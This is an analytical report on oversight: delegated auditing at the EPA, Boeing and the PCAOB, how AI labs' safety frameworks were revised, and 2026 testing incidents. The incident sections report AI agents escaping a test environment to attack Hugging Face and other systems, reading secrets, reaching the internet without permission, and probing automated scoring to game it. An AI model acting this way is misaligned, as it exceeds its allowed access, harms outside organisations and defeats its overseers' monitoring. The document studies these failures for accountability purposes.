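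Their design removes anything that affected all counties equally, but not effects of the emergency that differed between industrial counties and the rest. If factory employees kept driving to work while office employees stayed at home, pollution would have risen in industrial counties relative to others even with perfect compliance. States also responded differently. *Enforcement Discretion Policies in the United States* (Evans, Grant and colleagues, 2022) reports that many adopted relaxations of their own, so the federal announcement wasn't the only change in enforcement.

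The estimates also changed between versions. Early results showed 39% more cases and 19% more deaths, according to E&E News' *Study of emissions and virus deaths implicates EPA policy*. A later draft put the increase in particle pollution at 14%, according to Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID*. Revision is normal, but a deaths estimate that nearly halves must depend heavily on details of the method. The EPA's administrator, Andrew Wheeler, rejected the findings, according to Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*.

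The relaxation probably caused some of the lost monitoring, though lockdowns would have stopped some tests anyway. EDGI found that few facilities formally claimed the exemption and that many were failing to report before the pandemic. That could mean the policy mattered little, or that companies felt safe enough to skip a test without claiming the exemption. The evidence that the relaxation increased pollution is suggestive at best.

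Missing tests also make the question harder to answer later. In its memo, the EPA said it generally would not ask companies to catch up on missed monitoring that was due at intervals of less than three months. If a government waived AI audits during a crisis, it could at least require developers to preserve the model and its records so that an auditor could examine them afterwards.

### Delegated oversight at Boeing

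Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a race against Airbus, and Boeing's own employees carried out checks on the aircraft. In December 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of the A320, the 737's main competitor. The following summer American Airlines, for years a loyal Boeing customer, placed a large order with Airbus. Boeing gave up plans for a new aircraft and in August 2011 launched the MAX, which put larger engines on the existing 737.

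The engines changed how the plane handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single external sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft but delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the company pays them. The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published in September 2020, describes how this arrangement worked under commercial pressure. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the 737 MAX. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting,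 Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not report this to the FAA, which assumed in its guidance that pilots would react within four seconds.

In 2016, Boeing surveyed its employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% reported potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, also found signs of undue pressure and concluded that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to assess it.

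Part of the reason is that MCAS changed during development. Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail's control surface by as much as 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this change. As a result, the manuals did not mention MCAS. An AI developer could similarly make an audit out of date by giving a model new tools or permissions after the auditor has finished testing it.

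The FAA also made mistakes. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

Fear of financial loss did not prevent any of this. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, while the 20-month grounding and its consequences cost Boeing more than $20 billion. In the deterrence inequality, R and L were far larger than F, but they could deter only someone who expected a crash, and Boeing's engineers had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it.

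One disaster can't establish how often delegation fails. The FAA had delegated certification work for decades while flying became very safe, and a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and worth keeping. Investigators also examine failures far more closely than successes, so ordinary commercial pressure can look unusual in the documents. But the Boeing investigations show how evasion can work inside a company, which large statistical studies rarely can. People who knew relevant facts worked beside the official checkers, but those facts did not reach the FAA.

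### Inspecting the auditors

Oversight of financial auditors has a better record. Until 2002, American audit firms mostly reviewed one another. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspectors re-examine selected audits of listed companies.

Some foreign governments refused to admit inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), although local firms audited companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The main threat to this comparison is that countries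 that admit American inspectors may differ in other ways, such as how well their own regulators work. Access alone made a difference, because auditors could expect a visit even if the board did not inspect them every year.

In 2017, Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox studied audits of internal controls, the procedures that companies use to keep their accounts accurate. When inspectors found more deficiencies in an audit firm's work on controls, the firm later issued more adverse opinions. It gave more of them to companies whose accounts were wrong at the time, which suggests that it had become better at finding real problems and was not simply warning everyone out of fear. Audit fees also rose, a sign that auditors were doing more work. But inspectors may find the most deficiencies at firms that were already under pressure to improve, so the inspections may not have caused all of the improvement.

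Inspection can also drive out poor auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the 2002 reforms. Those that left had worse records than those that stayed, and their former clients became more likely to be warned by their next auditor that they might not survive. The reforms changed many rules at once, so this study can't isolate the effect of inspections. Still, all three studies found results in the same direction, consistent with those of the Gujarat trial.

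### Few developers, immature standards and rare disasters

The incentives in these studies should also apply to AI, because they are not specific to cars or bonds. The effect sizes will not carry over, and some of the remedies may not either.

Bennett and colleagues needed millions of tests to detect leniency that they could not have found in any single garage's records. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and if each has one audit a year, a regulator could wait decades for enough data to identify a lenient auditor. This is another reason to re-check part of every audit. Driving out bad auditors is also harder in a small market. Accounting could lose 600 small firms and still have enough left, but AI has so few qualified auditors that disqualifying one could leave a developer with nobody to hire.

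Lenient judgements are harder to recognise when standards are immature. Inspectors can check whether a car has too many unfinished self-checks, and a borrower eventually repays or defaults. AI auditing has no comparable test of whether an auditor was wrong to accept a company's safeguards, because a weak safeguard may go untested for years, so an auditor's reputation is a poor guarantee of quality. Auditors could build a more useful record by also making predictions that others can check within months, such as whether outside testers will be able to defeat a particular safeguard.

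The harms in most of these studies are frequent and modest. A company's insurance costs rise when it has too many injuries, which regularly reminds managers to be careful, but a developer that has never had a catastrophe gets no such reminder. Average effects can also mislead, because a few cases can cause much of the harm. In vehicle testing, the worst 1% of cars produce about 20% of emissions, so wrongly passing one of them does far more damage than wrongly passing a typical failing car. The imbalance could be much greater in AI, where a single wrongly approved model might do more harm than all the others combined. A rate of false approvals low enough for vehicle testing might therefore be unacceptable for frontier models.

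## How AI companies' safety commitments have changed

AI companies publish dated safety promises, so anyone can compare what a company promised when a danger was hypothetical with what it promised once its own models came close to posing it.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Among other things, they promised to have outsiders help test models before release, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to report publicly what their models could and couldn't do. Nine more companies had joined by the summer of 2024.

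*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their conduct. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

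The 11 companies that scored zero may still protect their weights well and say little about it, because describing their defences in detail would also help thieves. Silence is much stronger evidence of a broken promise when a company promised to publish something. High scores may overstate what companies did, since they rest largely on the companies' own accounts.

### Four companies' frameworks compared

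The White House commitments didn't specify what a company should do if a test went badly. Safety frameworks were meant to fill that gap. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to write their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

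The table compares the clauses that matter most under competition. The older wording comes from PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Fortune (2025), and *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025).

| Company and clause | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, pausing | 2023: "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind | February 2026: delay if clearly in the lead, or if every close rival has strong safeguards |
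| Anthropic, rivals | 2023: loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" | October 2024: "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival lacks equivalent ones |
| OpenAI, release threshold | 2023: no release above "medium risk" | April 2025: release "High" capability models if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI, rivals | 2023: no clause | April 2025: could "adjust accordingly" if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
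| Google DeepMind, rivals | May 2024: no clause | February 2025: adoption "may depend on" whether others "adopt similar protocols"; removed in September 2025 |
| Meta, pausing | No framework before 2025 | February 2025: "we will stop development" if a critical risk "cannot be mitigated" |

OpenAI's new release rule weakens its 2023 limit less than it appears to. The 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while "High" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 describes what a model can do with its refusals largely switched off, so a model could be "High" under the new measure and "medium" under the old one. The competitor clause is more clearly a weakening. To use it, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

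OpenAI also changed which dangers it tracks. It dropped persuasion, saying that this risk didn't meet its definition of severe harm, and moved a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided to a list for further research. It also gave AI self-improvement its own category.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind deleted the sentence that made its adoption of the protocols depend on other companies, and added thresholds for manipulation and for misaligned models. It kept the option of weaker security for a model whose capabilities resemble those of less secure public models.

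Meta's threshold for stopping development depends partly on what rivals' models can do. Meta counts a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Suppose Meta and a rival each have a model that could help someone make the same weapon. An attacker could use either one, so neither is essential, and Meta's promise to stop development would not apply to its model. If the rival used the same definition, its model would not count as critical either. Williams and colleagues note that it's unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

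### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Anthropic had already softened some details. In 2024, the company admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval produced rushed work.

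The 14 May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer required the company's next level of security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic activated that level for a new model, Claude Opus 4. The timing looks suspicious, but Anthropic justified the change by arguing that people seeking biological weapons were more likely to trick a released model than to steal one. It also activated the safeguards while still unsure whether the model required them, when it could have used that doubt as an excuse to wait.

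Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It separated what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic put the demanding standards, such as a strong argument that even a state-backed group could not misuse or steal the most capable models, in the industry list and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

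Anthropic kept a commitment to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research. It will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close. It will also delay, if necessary, to match its competitors' protections when it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither commitment applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is when the temptation to rush is greatest. Under the old policy, Anthropic would pause by default, and a reckless rival could justify an exception. Now it must pause only if it has good evidence about its rivals, which it may rarely have.

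Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial also gave unclear results. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.
- **The political climate.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act. Instead, policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
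- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** RAND, a research organisation, had judged the highest security standard "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. This is a fair point in its favour, because a promise is easier to criticise when a company openly abandons it than when the company keeps it in name but weakens its requirements.

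Critics object that Anthropic loosened its policy just as following it was about to become burdensome. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy at Anthropic. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls as a result. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, sees this as evidence that companies can't be trusted to write their own rules and judge their own compliance. The remark also supports Anthropic's case for change, because a threshold that gives staff a reason to misread test results may be worse than a weaker rule they can apply honestly.

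There is also some dispute about how firm the old promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The author concedes that readers could easily have thought the promise was binding.

### What the new policy added

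Anthropic replaced some of its promises to act with promises to explain. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In each report, it must state whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. If Anthropic relies heavily on rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead, it must publish its analysis of those rivals and get the report approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "public goals" rather than hard commitments.

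Outside review is mandatory only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's own leadership or the trust decides whether both conditions hold. Reviewers see an almost complete report and may publish their criticisms if they don't reveal confidential information.

Anthropic has since amended the policy four times, according to the changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In April it stated that it might pause even when neither of its commitments to delay applied, but it did not commit to doing so. Later that month it strengthened the policy by letting the trust demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. In July it added a requirement to disclose each redaction to the public, which its previous Risk Report had already done. It also narrowed the group guaranteed to see fully unredacted reports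 from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

The July version also redefined the threshold for automated AI research. If AI tools were doing most of the work but the overall pace of progress stayed constant because other sources of progress had slowed, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It argues that the trend would then probably continue rather than accelerate. The same threshold also determines when outside review becomes mandatory and when the two commitments to delay can apply.

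### How a competitor clause works

A competitor clause lets a developer relax a safeguard or a pause if rivals don't match it. For example, three companies might all block requests for help with biological weapons, with each allowed to match the least careful of the three. If one removes its filter because it annoys legitimate biologists, the other two may remove theirs, even though neither would have gone first. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival would slow this decline, but OpenAI could meet that condition with a poor filter if its rival had none.

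The decline can even start by mistake. Safeguards are often invisible from outside, and companies keep some secret for security reasons. If the second company wrongly concludes that the first has dropped its filter, it may drop its own. The first company can then truthfully say that a rival has no filter. Williams and colleagues note that companies struggle to measure even their own models' capabilities and safeguards, and that the companies' frameworks don't explain how they would assess those of other companies.

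The argument for these clauses is that restraint by one company may achieve little. If anyone can get help with a weapon from an unfiltered model, adding a filter to another model mostly sends attackers to the unfiltered one. The careful company may also lose customers, and with them money for safety research and influence on the rest of the industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

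This argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, but even there it assumes that attackers know about the unprotected model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues doubt all three assumptions. The argument is much weaker for accidents. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of three such models escapes is almost 3% if the risks are independent. A company that keeps its safeguards therefore prevents some harm whatever its rivals do. Losing the lead could still outweigh that benefit, but in Gan's race model, one lab slowing down alone achieved 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would.

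### The AI Safety Index

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published its latest *AI Safety Index*. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators gathered up to 3 June.

| Company | Grade | Score out of 4.3 | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
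| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some cited their competitors. This finding is more useful than the grades because anyone can check it against the published frameworks. The evidence is clearest for Anthropic and more mixed for Google DeepMind, which had deleted its broadest competitor clause the previous September.

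The grades are harder to interpret. The four companies that didn't answer the survey ranked in the bottom four. They may have weaker safety practices, or may just have told the institute less. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company took part in the survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence that the institute organised in 2025. A company with good safeguards could still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

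The reviewers chose their own weights, and not all of them graded every area. The institute published only averages, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between a B and a D. Small differences can also change a letter grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers are prominent voices on the dangers of advanced AI. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights and leave customers to add suitable controls. The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and must assume that companies' official reports are true.

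### Competition, new knowledge or new law

All four companies introduced or broadened a competitor clause between October 2024 and April 2025, which looks like a response to competition. The February 2025 deadline for the frameworks promised in Seoul explains why Meta published that month, but not why so many companies decided to mention their rivals.

Anthropic's own statements are better evidence. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company told Business Insider the 2026 revision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense with competitors "blazing ahead". These admissions carry some weight because they invited criticism, but blaming rivals is also more flattering to a company than blaming its own need for revenue.

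Companies changed many of their thresholds because they had learned more. Those that wrote about future models in 2023 were guessing, and some of their tests turned out to be too easy or too vague. But uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous doesn't justify dropping a promise to pause, since it could equally justify pausing sooner. In May 2025 Anthropic responded to the same kind of uncertainty by adding safeguards. By 2026 the next set of safeguards was much more expensive and perhaps impossible for one company to implement alone, so what Anthropic would lose by pausing mattered more than its new knowledge about testing.

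Companies now have two sets of rules mainly because of new legislation. California's SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework binding, which gives developers a reason to keep it vague. Shortly before the statute took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document, which Gallagher criticises for defining levels of risk without committing the company to any particular safeguard. If California enforces that document, and not the older policy containing Anthropic's pledge to pause, Anthropic could drop the pledge without changing its legal obligations.

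Laws can also lead companies to add commitments. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules, and it includes harmful manipulation, a category close to the persuasion risks the company stopped tracking in 2025. The manipulation section is tentative, and OpenAI still expects to handle most of these risks by monitoring models after release.

AI companies have sometimes slowed down despite competition. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had found preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, at which OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards even during development. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for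 two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. In November, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

The framework may have influenced the August pause, but so may the involvement of other OpenAI models in the previous month's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The November decision could also have had a commercial motive. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Altman presented it as a normal product decision about a model that wouldn't have served users well. Hobbhahn, a researcher, said in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* that it is "always hard to tell from the outside" whether a lab is sincere about pausing.

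OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. When Astra came close to that level, the company was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI now has to revise the rule knowing how hard it is to follow. Keeping the requirement for safeguards during development and making the conditions for stopping more precise would be better evidence of commitment than anything it wrote in 2023.

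## Case reports: safety testing under launch deadlines, 2024 to 2026

Outsiders learn how a company behaved in the weeks before a launch mostly from leaks, complaints by watchdog groups and the company's own account of what went wrong. These sources vary in quality and cover some companies much better than others.

### Early reports

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers now had days to assess OpenAI's new models, whereas some had spent six months testing GPT-4. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. Both newspapers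 relied heavily on anonymous sources, and neither showed that longer tests would have found anything the shorter ones missed.

Late safety reports are easier to verify because the dates are public. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later, explaining the delay by saying that the first release was experimental. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one in August. No law required either report at the time, but California's SB 53 now requires such reports.

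### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the release as part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework for safety. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but was taking precautions because it couldn't rule this out.

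A High rating in cybersecurity triggers several protections under OpenAI's framework, including one against the model deceiving its developers, hiding what it can do or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without this protection. The group argued that the release violated SB 53, a law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

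OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex had clarified it. On OpenAI's reading, the extra protection applies only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability in tests, and that the company's internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

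The Midas Project interpreted the duty as applying as soon as OpenAI declared the model High. OpenAI interpreted it as also requiring a second condition, and OpenAI decided whether that condition was met. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for autonomous work.

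OpenAI assumed that the model had a dangerous level of cyber capability because it couldn't rule this out, but it assumed that the model lacked autonomy even though it couldn't measure autonomy properly. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, the protection would have applied even on the company's own reading.

OpenAI's interpretation has some logic. A model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything, so a company might sensibly reserve a burdensome protection for models that can. OpenAI also published its reading, but only with the release, when a stricter reading would already have been disruptive. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the documents did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI should have admitted that it hadn't followed or updated its plan.

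The framework and the safety report are both public, so the facts of this case are unusually well documented. The dispute is over what the rule means, and OpenAI can act on its own reading until a court or regulator rules on it. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked. SB 53's good-faith exemption might protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance, but not a failure to follow the framework.

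### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times investigation that DT Next reprinted. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

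The Times reporters saw messages containing the warnings, which makes the account stronger than one based on memory alone. But they paraphrased the emails, and the employees were anonymous. The newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, and he recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In the remarks the article quotes, he did not deny the exchange took place.

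OpenAI's own technical report is the best source on what happened next because it contains admissions that hurt the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed in late May that agents (models that act on their own over many steps) were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

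The attack on Hugging Face began in earnest on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but did not know whose it was. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own models were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

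The evidence only partly supports the claim that a launch deadline caused the attack. The weak monitoring that the employees warned about is why OpenAI took so long to notice the attack, and the executives' reply shows that the release schedule influenced how they treated the warning. But nobody has reported that the staff on call in June were thinking about a launch. According to OpenAI (2026), the attack was driven mainly by a research prototype that the company never intended to release. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product.

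The computing power needed for monitoring may have mattered as well as speed. Before July, OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run or test in which models used tools. When it extended the monitoring in August, OpenAI estimated that this took about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company short of computing power can therefore save a good deal of it by leaving a test unmonitored.

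### How the disclosures grew

OpenAI disclosed the attack within about a day of tracing it to its own models, but the full extent of its problem took three months to emerge.

| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face |
| 28 July | The models also used four accounts on four other services, and a few more in other tests |
| 26 August | OpenAI had missed warnings in May and June; agents had also read 956 stored secrets in its own systems |
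| September | Dozens more incidents, some affecting American and Australian government websites; agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users |
| 25 September | Another model had reached the internet without permission on 20 September |
| 23 October | OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity |

The September entries come from Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), and the last entry comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

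A growing list of cases can mean that a company is hiding things and releasing them only under pressure, or that it is searching its records honestly and finding more. OpenAI wrote on 28 July that its review was still under way, so it did not present the early figures as final. But it also described the other cases as "a small number", which turned out to be badly wrong. By 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal had written to Altman that the agents' activity was more sprawling than OpenAI had previously disclosed (Blumenthal (2026)).

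OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse the incident independently, and gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had said in July that its models attacked Hugging Face to steal the test answers. METR and Redwood found instead that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it.

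But OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July, which covers most of the attack but none of the warnings. Outsiders could therefore check what the models did far better than they could check what managers knew beforehand. For evidence of what managers knew, the public still depends on OpenAI's own report and the leaked emails.

### The dispute over the "Critical" threshold

"Critical" is the highest level of danger in OpenAI's framework. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

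Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* that several outside experts thought the models in the July attack fitted this description. The models had worked without guidance for days and had used previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face, which was trying to keep intruders out. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that a plain reading of the rule would make them Critical. He also identified the best counterargument, which is that the definition requires a model to find flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the ones used in the attack were severe enough.

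Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models met the threshold. A spokesperson answered that a thorough review was under way and that a technical report would follow. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol on sale but deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and restricted access to it, so it may have done most of what a Critical rating would have required for the prototype. It never announced such a rating. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the company's first model to reach the Critical level. If that is right, OpenAI either judged that the prototype fell short of that level or never formally judged it.

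This wording gives OpenAI even more discretion than the GPT-5.3-Codex clause. OpenAI decides whether a model is Critical and also writes the standard for ending the halt. Its Safety Advisory Group, which recommends the safeguards, consists of OpenAI leaders. An outside auditor would have no test to apply. A more useful rule would name the evidence that requires a halt, such as any attack by a model on a real company's systems, and keep the halt in place until someone outside OpenAI had checked the repairs.

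OpenAI was more cautious with Astra. By 7 August, it had slowed the model's development and told the White House that it planned to delay the release, without waiting for proof that the model was Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Some Astra training had resumed under tighter security by 18 August. Whether that was consistent with a promise to "halt" depends on whether OpenAI had specified its standard by then, which OpenAI would have to confirm.

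### Similar disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic said in late July that its Claude models had hacked three companies during testing. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the models were running without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic uses on its public versions. OpenAI had also switched off its usual safeguards for the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. This is a good reason, since a test with the safeguards on would understate the danger, but it means that a company may have its weakest protections in place when it runs its most capable models.

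Meta disclosed in early August that a model in development had hacked an outside system. The company blamed a mistake by an independent testing company, according to a news report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026). If Meta is right, hiring an outside tester can introduce new risks even as it adds oversight. Google has also revealed that its models attacked other systems during tests, according to DT Next.

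Four rival companies with different managers had the same kind of failure within months of each other. That points to something they share, such as more capable models and pressure to test them quickly, and makes it harder to blame any one executive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, thought OpenAI's security and training were unusually poor, but said the other companies were not much better. The accounts of the other three companies include nothing like the emails from OpenAI's staff, so there is no comparable evidence that their executives put a release date ahead of a warning.

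### Pauses and a withheld release

OpenAI also held back several times in 2026.

| What OpenAI held back | When | What the public already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access to a model trained for long tasks | Before 20 July | Nothing |
| Part of its training, for two weeks | From late July | Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July |
| Development of Astra | By 7 August | OpenAI had admitted responsibility for the attack |
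| Training of its most capable models | From late September to 1 October | OpenAI had disclosed dozens of incidents, though not yet the latest one |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced 28 September | OpenAI had announced its second training pause three days earlier |

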